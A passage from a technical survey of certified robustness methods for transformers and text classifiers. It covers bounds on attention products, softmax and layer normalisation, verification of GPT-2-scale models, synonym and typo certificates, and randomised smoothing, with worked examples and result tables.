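When U₁ is smaller, the ReLU is zero and U₁ remains. Otherwise the ReLU equals the difference, and subtracting it leaves U₂. An upper bound on this expression needs a lower bound on the ReLU, and α(U₁ − U₂) is one for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

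qk ≤ (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

This is also a plane. At α = 0 it is the plane Shi and colleagues used, and at α = 1 it is the other one. The lower planes blend the same way.

In the example with q = 1 + x and k = x, the two lower planes become −1 − x and 3x − 1, so their blend is

−1 + (4α − 1)x

The blended lower bound has a minimum of −2 for α = 0, −4 for α = 1 and −1 for α = ¼. If the margin were qk + 1.5, neither plane alone would prove robustness, but the blend with α = ¼ would. Using both planes at once would not raise the bound above −1, since both equal −1 at x = 0.

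The ReLU is convenient for deriving the blend but not necessary. Huang and colleagues had already published the blend in January 2026, as a weighted average of the two planes found in 2020. Both planes have the same average error, and so does every blend of them, so they could not use average error to choose the best blend for a given input. Instead, they adjusted the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin.

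Huang and colleagues also tried planes tangent to two quadratic surfaces that enclose qk, one curved upwards and one downwards. In the example, the upper surface is k + 1 − ½(q − 1 − k)², and its tangent at the centre is k + 1, the equal blend. Other tangents offer no advantage for a single product, because over the box every valid upper plane lies on or above some blend. In line with this, blends had a larger average radius than tangents in all 18 combinations of network and norm tested.

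### How much the blends gain

Huang and colleagues certified changes to one word in 60 cases from Yelp and 50 from SST. Their average ℓ₁ radii were modestly larger than those obtained with fixed planes.

| Data | Layers | Fixed planes | Optimised blends | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.156 | 1.275 | 10% |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.081 | 1.141 | 6% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.653 | 0.715 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 2.859 | 2.868 | 0.3% |
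| SST | 2 | 2.056 | 2.124 | 3% |
| SST | 3 | 1.505 | 1.554 | 3% |

On three-layer networks, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds with blends and up to 21 seconds with fixed planes.

Liu and colleagues tested deeper networks. For each dataset they used standard encoders with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each of the ten models, 1,400 in total, searching for the largest ℓ₁ radius they could certify for a change to a single word.

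BuFFeT has two versions. One optimises every α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. With one layer, it performed about as well as fixed planes on SST and slightly better on Yelp. Its radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with fixed planes for six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These ratios are best cases, not averages, so they don't contradict the smaller gains that Huang and colleagues found. The optimised version did worse than the fixed planes in one of the 1,400 tasks.

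A small gain at one layer is expected when only one word changes, because in the first attention layer both factors vary only in that word's score with itself. For a 32-word sentence and keys of length 64, that score accounts for 64 of the head's 65,536 score products. In all the others, at least one factor is fixed, so the planes are exact. From the second layer on, every position depends on the changed word, so the choice of plane matters almost everywhere.

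The other version sets each α to 0 or 1 by the area rule that DeepPoly uses for ReLUs. It reached up to 1.8 times the baseline's radius at six layers, though it fell below the baseline on some tasks. The source of its gains is unclear. The rule compares the largest and smallest values of U₁ − U₂, which always have equal magnitude over the box (4 and −4 in the example). Liu and colleagues' formulas therefore always produce a tie, so the gains must depend on how the program breaks ties or on tighter ranges than those formulas provide.

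The optimised version is much slower because each gradient step takes about as long as a complete run with fixed planes. The table gives the average time, in seconds, to find the largest certified radius for one task using two graphics processors.

| Model | SST, fixed | SST, rule | SST, optimised | Yelp, fixed | Yelp, rule | Yelp, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
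| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

For the six-layer SST model, the optimised version takes about 974 seconds per task, compared with 11 for fixed planes. At that rate, all 140 tasks would take about 38 hours. A better starting point might save some of this time. In one run plotted by Liu and colleagues, the search started from random values of α and took about 600 steps to do better than the fixed planes. They suggest starting from the fixed planes instead, and Huang and colleagues already start close to them.

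The larger radii show that blending tightens the bounds, but not how close the certified radius is to the true one. Liu and colleagues do not compare their radii with successful attacks. The evidence is also limited to small encoders, and these comparisons change only one word's embedding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) adds that such balls can represent substitutions, but not inserted, deleted or swapped words.

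Products are only one source of looseness. On a three-layer SST model with a fixed radius, optimising the blends for 100 steps raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46 per cent on average. A tighter bound on softmax raised it by 1.18 per cent, and the two together raised it by 1.61 per cent.

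## Bounding softmax and normalisation, and moving to larger transformers

A verifier reaches softmax with a range for every attention score and must then bound the probabilities that softmax computes from those scores.

### One step at a time

With three scores, the first probability is

p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier treats this as a chain of simple operations:

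1. Enclose each exponential between a tangent below and a chord above.
2. Add up these lines to bound the sum.
3. Enclose the reciprocal of the sum between two lines.
4. Multiply the result by e^(s₁), using planes like those for queries and keys.

DeepT avoids the last step by dividing the top and bottom by e^(s₁):

p₁ = 1/S, where S = 1 + e^(s₂ − s₁) + e^(s₃ − s₁)

Each step starts from the loose ranges of the step before. Suppose all three scores lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1. The line 1 + x can serve as a lower bound for the exponential. At x = −1 the line is 0 while the exponential is about 0.37, so the verifier has to allow for S = 1, although the true minimum of S is about 1.74. The upper bound on p₁ is therefore 1, although its true maximum is e/(e + 2), about 0.576.

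In the middle of the box, where every score is 0.5 and p₁ is ⅓, the upper bound is 0.689. A verifier that skipped the lines and inserted the most extreme scores would get a tighter bound of 0.576 everywhere.

### Curved bounds

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep the bounds curved for as long as possible. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of p₁ over the box. A chord of the reciprocal gives

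p₁ ≤ M + m − MmS

with the exponentials in S left as they are. In the example this is 0.731 − 0.090S. The bound is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid upper bound. For the lower bound, they put chords in place of the exponentials but keep the reciprocal curved. This gives a convex function, and every plane tangent to it is a valid lower bound.

Their second construction starts from p₁ = e^(−ln S). The function ln S, known as log-sum-exp, is convex, so one chord of the outer exponential is enough for an upper bound. In the example, p₁ ≤ 0.753 − 0.321 ln S. These are the values of all the bounds in the middle of the box, where p₁ is 0.333:

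| Bound on p₁ | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (extreme scores) | 0.155 | 0.576 |
| Lines at every step | 0.227 | 0.689 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, curved | 0.245 | 0.463 |
| Log-sum-exp, curved | 0.296 | 0.400 |

Wei and colleagues proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the other curved upper bound, which is always at least as tight as the linear one. For the lower bounds, they proved that log-sum-exp is at least as tight as the other curved bound only when there are two scores. With more scores, log-sum-exp is usually tighter, but not always.

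Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so for attention they use the tangent plane at the midpoint of the score ranges. This still approximates the function linearly, but only once. They tested it on three attention networks that classify MNIST digits, using the first 500 test images. The table gives the percentage of images certified. The last column shows results for a variant of log-sum-exp that measures every score relative to the one with the highest midpoint.

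| Network | Change per pixel | Lines at every step | Exponential and reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Large | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

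For the medium network and the larger change, the best tangent planes certified four times as many images as the lines. On a transformer for SST sentences, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points, so softmax was probably not the main obstacle there.

### All the scores at once

A verifier can also bound softmax directly with a plane, without decomposing it. But softmax may be convex, concave or a mixture along each score over the given range, so n scores can produce 3ⁿ combinations. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids enumerating these by using the fact that p₁ rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its lower plane passes through the corner of the box where p₁ is smallest. The plane's slope along each score depends only on the edge of the box that leaves this corner in that direction, so the computation grows linearly with n.

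They reported certified radii rather than percentages. For changes to one word, their average radii on three-layer SST models were at most 9 per cent larger than with Shi and colleagues' method. On six-layer Yelp models they were 1.45 to 2.91 times as large, in about the same running time. (The abstract gives a maximum of 3.24, which the table of results does not contain.)

The published formula is not sound, however. Take two scores, with s₁ between 0 and 1 and s₂ between −1 and 0. The smallest p₁ is 0.5, when both are 0. Raising s₁ to 1 adds 0.231, and so does lowering s₂ to −1, so the formula's lower plane is

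0.5 + 0.231s₁ − 0.231s₂

At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the plane's value is 0.962, which is above the true p₁ of 0.881. The paper's more cautious formula, for monotonic functions in general, gives 0.893, which is also too high. Both formulas measure each slope with the other score held at the corner, but the slope can shrink as that score moves away from the corner. Unless the software uses a different formula, Zhang and colleagues' larger radii are not certificates.

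*DROWN* (2025), a later method from some of the same researchers, targets the ReLUs rather than softmax. It carries two pairs of linear bounds through the network, based on different relaxations of the earlier ReLUs, and uses both to tighten the ranges of later neurons. Zhang, Du and colleagues report certified radii up to 4.68 times the baseline's on transformers, with about twice the running time.

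### Only a few corners matter

Verification usually requires the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of the probabilities, such as c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃, rather than the probabilities themselves. The coefficients come from the value vectors and the later layers. Suppose the three scores again lie between 0 and 1 and the coefficients are 1, 0 and −1, so the sum is p₁ − p₃.

Bounding each probability separately gives an upper bound on p₁ − p₃ of 0.576 − 0.155 = 0.421. No input reaches this bound, because p₁ is largest when s₂ is 0 and p₃ is smallest when s₂ is 1. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one does not tighten it, since 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155 sum to one and each lies within its own range.

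Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact maximum. Write yⱼ for e^(sⱼ), so that the sum becomes

(c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + c₃y₃) / (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

If only y₁ varies, the sum has the form (c₁y₁ + A)/(y₁ + D), and its slope is (c₁D − A)/(y₁ + D)². The numerator does not contain y₁, so the slope never changes sign and the sum is largest at one end of y₁'s range. Moving each score in turn to its best end leads to a corner of the box where the sum is at least as large as at the starting point, so the maximum is at a corner.

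For a 32-word sentence there are 2³² corners, more than four billion, but nearly all can be ruled out. The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, so raising a score increases it exactly when that score's coefficient is above the current average. At the best corner, every score whose coefficient is above the maximum must be at the top of its range, and every score whose coefficient is below it must be at the bottom. The maximum is not known in advance, but once the coefficients are sorted, only 33 corners fit this pattern. In the example there are four:

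| Scores at 1 (the others are at 0) | p₁ − p₃ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| s₁ | (e − 1)/(e + 2) = 0.364 |
| s₁ and s₂ | (e − 1)/(2e + 1) = 0.267 |
| All three | 0 |

The exact maximum is 0.364. Some scores in the box attain this value, so a verifier that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges cannot prove a tighter upper bound. With 16 scores, checking the 17 remaining corners took 0.0004 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds for all 65,536, and the answers agreed to within rounding error.

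Rezazadeh and Davoodi use this in a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which first runs linear bound propagation to obtain the score ranges. The coefficients also vary with the input, so the verifier replaces each one with its lower bound to bound the margin from below. This is sound because the probabilities are never negative. For a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with the image cut into 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, plain CROWN certified 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images and Vertex-CROWN certified 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits and the same limit on pixel changes, the figures were only 0.1 and 1.2 per cent.

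They also compared it with α-CROWN and the branch-and-bound version of α,β-CROWN, which had 600 seconds per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems certified on small attention blocks. A dash means they reported no result.

| Block | ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2 | – | 74.2 |
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
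| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| 6 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3 | – | 59.1 |
| Several heads, residual connection | 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | – | 33.7 |
| Several heads, residual connection | 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | – | 16.3 |

Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds per problem, α-CROWN 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound 268 to 395 seconds. The two comparisons with branch and bound used only 24 problems each, and Vertex-CROWN led by three problems in one and five in the other. Branch and bound returned "unknown" on many of these problems, and more time might have settled some. In the fifth row, α-CROWN did better than Vertex-CROWN, probably because α-CROWN optimises its slopes through the whole network, whereas Vertex-CROWN is exact only for one softmax at a time.

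When more layers follow the attention block, the verifier must bound those too. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Rezazadeh and Davoodi took the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class. At ε = 0.02, this raised the share of certified test images from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent, for a network that classifies 70.8 per cent correctly. On a similar MNIST network, the combination took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Almost all the extra time went on the ranges and coefficients, while sorting took 0.02 per cent of the total.

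### Scores that move together

The value 0.364 is exact for a box in which the three scores vary independently, but in a transformer they all depend on the same input. Suppose each score is the sum of a part shared by all three, between 0 and 0.8, and a separate part between 0 and 0.2. Every score still ranges from 0 to 1, so a verifier that keeps only the ranges gets 0.364. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the shared part cancels and the true maximum is (e^0.2 − 1)/(e^0.2 + 2), about 0.069.

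Zonotopes can keep this information because scores that depend on the same input share noise terms. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) extends the idea to polynomials in the noise terms. Its method subtracts the scores exactly before bounding softmax, and writes all the resulting probabilities in the same noise terms. The bound on the difference between two probabilities then accounts for one falling as the other rises.

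Looseness also comes from sources other than correlated scores. When Rezazadeh and Davoodi solved softmax exactly in tests on tiny networks, the largest remaining errors came from the bounds on the values and, where a ReLU layer followed, from the relaxation of that layer.

### Layer normalisation

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is affine and loses no precision. Dividing by the standard deviation σ is harder to bound, because the numerator and σ both depend on every number at the position.

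For two numbers a > b, both a minus the mean and σ equal (a − b)/2, so the normalised value of a is always 1. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, the numerator and σ each range from 0.4 to 0.6, and a verifier that bounds them separately can only place the normalised value between 0.67 and 1.5. If each number may move by 0.5 instead of 0.1, σ can reach 0 and bounding them separately gives no upper bound. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, but with a constant of 10⁻⁵ the verifier must still allow for the numerator being multiplied by up to 316.

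Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an identity to bound the normalised numbers. If the constant is ignored, the d normalised numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to d, so none of them can exceed √(d − 1) in size. In the two-number example this limit is 1, which removes the excess above the true value. For GPT-2, a language model with 768 numbers per position, it is about 27.7. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely as layers are added, but it is the same for every ε, so on its own it is far too loose to certify a small perturbation.

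Most experiments avoid the problem by changing the network. Zhang and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues and Liao and colleagues in dropping the division when they tested GaLileo. They did this to improve certification rates and say that it hardly affects performance. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested single blocks without layer normalisation. Another option is batch normalisation, which uses a mean and variance that are fixed after training. A verifier can therefore treat it as an affine layer, which makes it attractive for vision-transformer benchmarks.

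As with sparsemax, a certificate for the simplified network does not apply to a standard transformer, even one of the same size trained on the same data. The standard transformer may also be less robust, because it divides by σ and the simplified network does not. At a position where σ is 0.1, this division makes most small changes about ten times larger.

### Larger models

Depth severely limits certification even with the division removed. In the GaLileo experiments, Shi and colleagues' method certified an average ℓ₂ radius of 0.328 for a change to one word in SST models with three layers of width 128. The average fell to 0.083 with six layers and 0.0037 with twelve. The largest model, with twelve layers of width 512, had an average radius of 0.009. It has about 14 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, if its attention heads are the usual size.

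Those models are encoders that classify text, while the language models behind chatbots are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* proves the equivalence in its title and uses it to certify one-layer decoders. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to produce fairness certificates for language models.

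Zhang and colleagues worked with full pretrained models and kept standard layer normalisation. They allowed every number in every token's embedding to change by up to ε. To avoid accumulating noise terms from layer to layer, they approximated all the earlier layers with one linear function around the original input. They kept its largest terms, 128 of 6,144 for GPT-2, and added a remainder meant to cover everything else.

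The first layer needs no such approximation, so the results there are proofs. At ε = 0.001, the token receiving the most attention provably stays the same in 70.2 per cent of the cases tested in GPT-2's first layer. Attacks showed that no method could prove more than 72.7 per cent. The certificates also revealed a difference between two attention heads that earlier research had labelled as finding repeated tokens. At ε = 0.0005, one head's most-attended token was certified to stay the same on all 60 test prompts, and the other's on only one.

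For deeper layers and the model's final answer, Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder by sampling the error of the linear approximation and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 attempts, but the error could be larger at a point they did not sample. The results are therefore not proofs, and they are not probabilistic certificates either because they have no stated confidence. A rigorous remainder is available, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

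With the estimated remainder, the verifier accepted 95 per cent of the SST inputs for BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, at ε = 0.002. For GPT-2 at the same ε, the predicted next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 of 50. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so none of these perturbation sets includes an actual word substitution.

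In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check single layers because, they state, verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler replacement network to imitate one part of a layer with features that people can read. Ladner and Althoff prove an upper limit δ on the difference between the original and the replacement over a set of hidden states, mainly for GPT-2 but also for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The calculation covers the ordinary feedforward part of a layer or a reconstruction of its output, so the verifier does not have to bound softmax.

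The sets of hidden states also come from running the model on paraphrases and enclosing the results, not from bounds on the earlier layers. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every possible output of one block lies within the set checked for the next block. For one replacement network in the middle of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff estimate that the set is about five times too small for such a proof.

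| Network | Parameters in the full model | Permitted change | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer encoder, no division by σ | About 14 million, without embeddings | One word, ℓ₂ | Same label | Proved up to 0.009 on average |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | All tokens, ε = 0.002 | Same label | 95%, estimated remainder |
| GPT-2, first layer | 124 million | All tokens, ε = 0.001 | Same most-attended token | 70.2%, proved |
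| GPT-2, whole | 124 million | All tokens, ε = 0.002 | Same next token | 40%, estimated remainder |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 355 million | All tokens, ε = 0.0005 | Same most-attended token | 41.1%, estimated remainder |
| Llama 3.2, single layers | 1 billion | Hidden states around sampled paraphrases | Replacement network within δ | Bound proved layer by layer |

Deployed models are far larger than GPT-2. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) lists the open model DeepSeek V3.2 at 685 billion parameters, about 5,500 times as many. Computing time may become impractical long before models reach that size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the second layer, an input took about 22 seconds for GPT-2 and about 2,700 seconds for GPT-2 medium, which has less than three times as many parameters.

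## Certificates for changed words: worst-case bounds and random sampling

A certificate for a ball around a word's embedding covers word changes only if the ball contains other words. Liu and colleagues point out that such a certificate rules out any successful synonym attack inside the ball, but this is trivially true if the ball contains no synonyms. The balls in the GPT-2 experiments were too small to contain any other token. In *ANTONIO*, a paper on generating language benchmarks for verifiers, Casadio calls this kind of result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because it gives no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

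Sentences are separate points in the embedding space, and most of the space between them corresponds to no text. Images have this problem less, since almost any small change to an image gives another image. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe this "embedding gap" for any program that converts objects into numbers before passing them to a network. They argue that a specification should cover only the inputs the network will receive in use, but that usually nobody can define that set exactly, so most specifications cover small regions around the training examples instead.

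### Boxes around altered sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured the gap and proposed a way to narrow it. They used two collections of questions, one for recognising when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and the other for recognising medical queries. A pretrained encoder turns each whole sentence into a vector, which a small ReLU network with 30 inputs then classifies. The verifier checks only the small network.

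They altered each sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions, and took the smallest box that contained them, instead of drawing a ball of fixed size. Before computing the boxes, they rotated the axes to fit the data, which makes the boxes tighter. To measure coverage, they generated a large pool of altered sentences and counted how many fell into at least one box. Most alterations were typos, deleted or repeated words, and changes of word order or tense. The medical pool also included rewrites by Polyjuice, a language model.

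The table compares these boxes with cubes, in which every coordinate may change by the same amount. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and Marabou is an exact one. All figures are percentages, and a dash means no result was reported.

| Questions | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity | Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67 | – | 1.95 |
| Chatbot identity | Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
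| Chatbot identity | Boxes from word changes | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical | Cubes, ±0.005 | 97.86 | – | 0.09 |
| Medical | Cubes, ±0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Medical | Boxes from rewrites | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

The results for the small cubes support the objection. ERAN verified nearly all of them for medical queries, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. The boxes built from word changes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet Marabou verified over six times as many of them and they contained more sentences, so a region's shape matters as well as its size.

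The last column counts the sentences in every region, proved or not. For example, one large box around all the identity questions contained 50.91 per cent of the sentences, but ERAN could not prove it. The share of altered sentences that a proof covers must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower for the identity questions, where Marabou proved only about one box in nine. Training the network against attacks inside the boxes raised the share of boxes that Marabou proved to 45 per cent for the identity questions and 82 per cent for the medical ones. α,β-CROWN reached 88 per cent on the medical boxes.

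In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only proved boxes and found that these contained up to 70.6 per cent of the altered medical sentences. The sentences were probably the same ones that had defined the boxes, because the totals match and the share of sentences inside stays close to the share of boxes proved, which was 73.5 per cent for the same network. The result is therefore weak evidence about unseen wording.

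A box can also contain sentences from the wrong class. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. It turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewrites from each collection and judged that the original label still held for 78 and 70 per cent of the identity questions, and for 88 and 74 per cent of the medical ones. Even so, at most 3 of the 3,400 identity boxes and none of the 989 medical boxes were both proved and found to contain a sentence from the other class.

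Even a perfect box would not guarantee that the classifier recognises every paraphrase, because the encoder could place a new one anywhere. One can only embed the new sentence and check whether it falls inside a verified box.

### Every synonym on a list

The alternative is to fix the permitted words first and then choose a region that contains them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allow each word up to eight substitutes, chosen using word vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. A language model removes substitutes that make the sentence implausible. An attacker may replace every word at once, so a typical IMDB film review has about 10³¹ versions.

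Giving all synonyms the same embedding fails as a way to make a model robust, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with very different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead draw a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes. If "good" has the vector (1, 2), "great" (2, 4) and "fine" (3, 1), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 4 in the second. The box covers every permitted word, so the objection to balls does not apply. It also contains points that match no word, such as (3, 4), which may cause a certificate to fail. IBP then carries the boxes through the network. For LSTMs and attention, Jia and colleagues added interval rules for softmax and for products, whose extremes lie at the four combinations of the two intervals'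 endpoints.

With ordinary training the resulting bounds are useless, so they train on the bound itself. The training loss is

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the loss over all substitutions

and the boxes grow from single points to full size during training. Starting at full size cost 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The network also learns a transformation of the word vectors that makes substitutes fit more snugly into a box. Without this step, no convolutional network certified more than 52.2 per cent of the development reviews.

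The table gives results for 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The true accuracy over all permitted substitutions lies between the share of reviews certified and the share still classified correctly after an attack.

| Training | Convolutional, certified | Convolutional, survived attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| With random substitutions added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
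| On the bound | 74.2% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the convolutional network trained on the bound, robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. The robust network classified only 86 per cent of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. An early attention network that compares pairs of sentences reached 72.4 per cent certified accuracy on that task.

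### A limited number of changes

An attacker who can replace every word is more powerful than most real ones. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the number of changed words or characters to δ. They use a simplex, a region whose corners are the original sentence and stretched versions of each single change. A box cannot express this limit because it lets every word change at once.

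Let x be the vector of the original sentence and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences that single changes make to x. For δ = 3, the corners are x, x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and so on. A sentence with changes 1, 2 and 3 has the vector x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, the average of the corners x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. The simplex therefore contains every sentence with up to three changes in different places.

The simplex gives tighter bounds than a box in the first layer. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each substitution can move a neuron's input by at most 0.1 in either direction. A box must allow for a movement of 2 in each direction, but the largest movement at a corner of the simplex is 0.3. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary intervals.

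With so few changes, Huang and colleagues could also try every variant of the shorter sentences, which gives the exact answer. For the SST film-review sentences and up to three keyboard typos, that meant as many as 1.4 million variants of one sentence. These are the accuracies of small convolutional networks that read the text character by character:

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Every variant tried |
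|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Against attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Testing every variant shows that the network trained against attacks is not the most robust of the four, although it appears to be when tested only with an attack. In one case that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned the network's prediction from negative to positive. For up to three synonym substitutions, the gap between this network and the one trained on the bound almost disappears, with exact accuracies of 74.6 and 76.5 per cent respectively. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 such variants, so one could run the network on all of them instead of computing bounds.

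Deletions and insertions need a different method because they shift every later word. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) lets the user specify the permitted edits, such as "delete up to two filler words and replace up to two words by synonyms". Its method, ARC, uses the fact that an LSTM processes words from left to right and many edited sentences share a beginning.

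For deletions, ARC roughly works by computing a box S(i, k) that contains every state the LSTM can be in after the first i words of the original, with k of them deleted. If word i is kept, the state comes from S(i − 1, k) by one LSTM step, and if it is deleted, the state comes unchanged from S(i − 1, k − 1). The verifier computes both and takes a box around them. A 20-word sentence with up to two deletions has 211 versions, but the verifier needs only about 60 boxes, and the gap grows quickly with the number of edits. Merging the two cases into one box loses precision at every step, so ARC, too, relies on training the LSTM on its bounds.

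### A vote over altered copies

All these methods have to bound the values computed inside the network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by randomly altering the input many times, running the network on each altered copy and returning the majority prediction. A small change to the sentence can shift only a limited share of these predictions, however complicated the network is.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, hides most of the words at random. Suppose a review has 30 words and each copy shows six of them. If an attacker changes two words, both are hidden with probability

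(24/30) · (23/29) = 0.634

and in that case the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most 36.6 per cent of the votes. If the correct one of two classes keeps more than half of the votes after losing that share, the verdict is safe whatever the two new words are.

Nobody can run all 593,775 possible copies cheaply, so the share of votes has to be estimated. Suppose 4,600 of 5,000 random copies, or 92 per cent, vote "positive", the class that an earlier small sample had picked. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, the true share is, with confidence 1 − α, at least

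0.92 − √(ln(1/α) / (2 · 5,000))

For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01 and the lower limit is 0.899. Subtracting the votes that an attacker could change gives the following:

| Changed words | Chance that all are hidden | Votes at risk | Votes guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.699 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.397 |

The certificate covers any two changed words, with 99 per cent confidence. If only 100 copies had been run, 92 of them positive, the lower limit would be 0.768 and the certificate would cover only one changed word. Running more copies cannot extend the certificate to three words, because even a unanimous vote would leave only 0.499, below the 0.5 needed for a majority. Showing three words per copy instead of six would certify four changes from the same vote, but few classifiers could reach 92 per cent from three words out of thirty.

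A certificate that a prediction will stay the same when any two words are changed also covers replacing "loved" with "hated", even though that ought to change the verdict. For sentiment, a large certified number of word changes may therefore mean that the classifier is insensitive to words that should affect its prediction.

*SAFER* (2020) stays closer to meaning by replacing words at random with others from a network of synonyms. Each word has its own set of random replacements, and the guarantee depends on how much the sets of two synonyms overlap. If each set has ten members and they share nine, one can pair the random draws so that they agree nine times out of ten. After three such substitutions, the copies still agree with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so at most 27.1 per cent of the votes could change. If the sets are identical, no votes could change, but the two words then always have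 the same effect on the vote. Merging synonyms has the same problem, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) also criticises SAFER for it. The synonym network connects many unrelated words, and in that paper's tests SAFER gained some robustness only when its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96 to 82 per cent.

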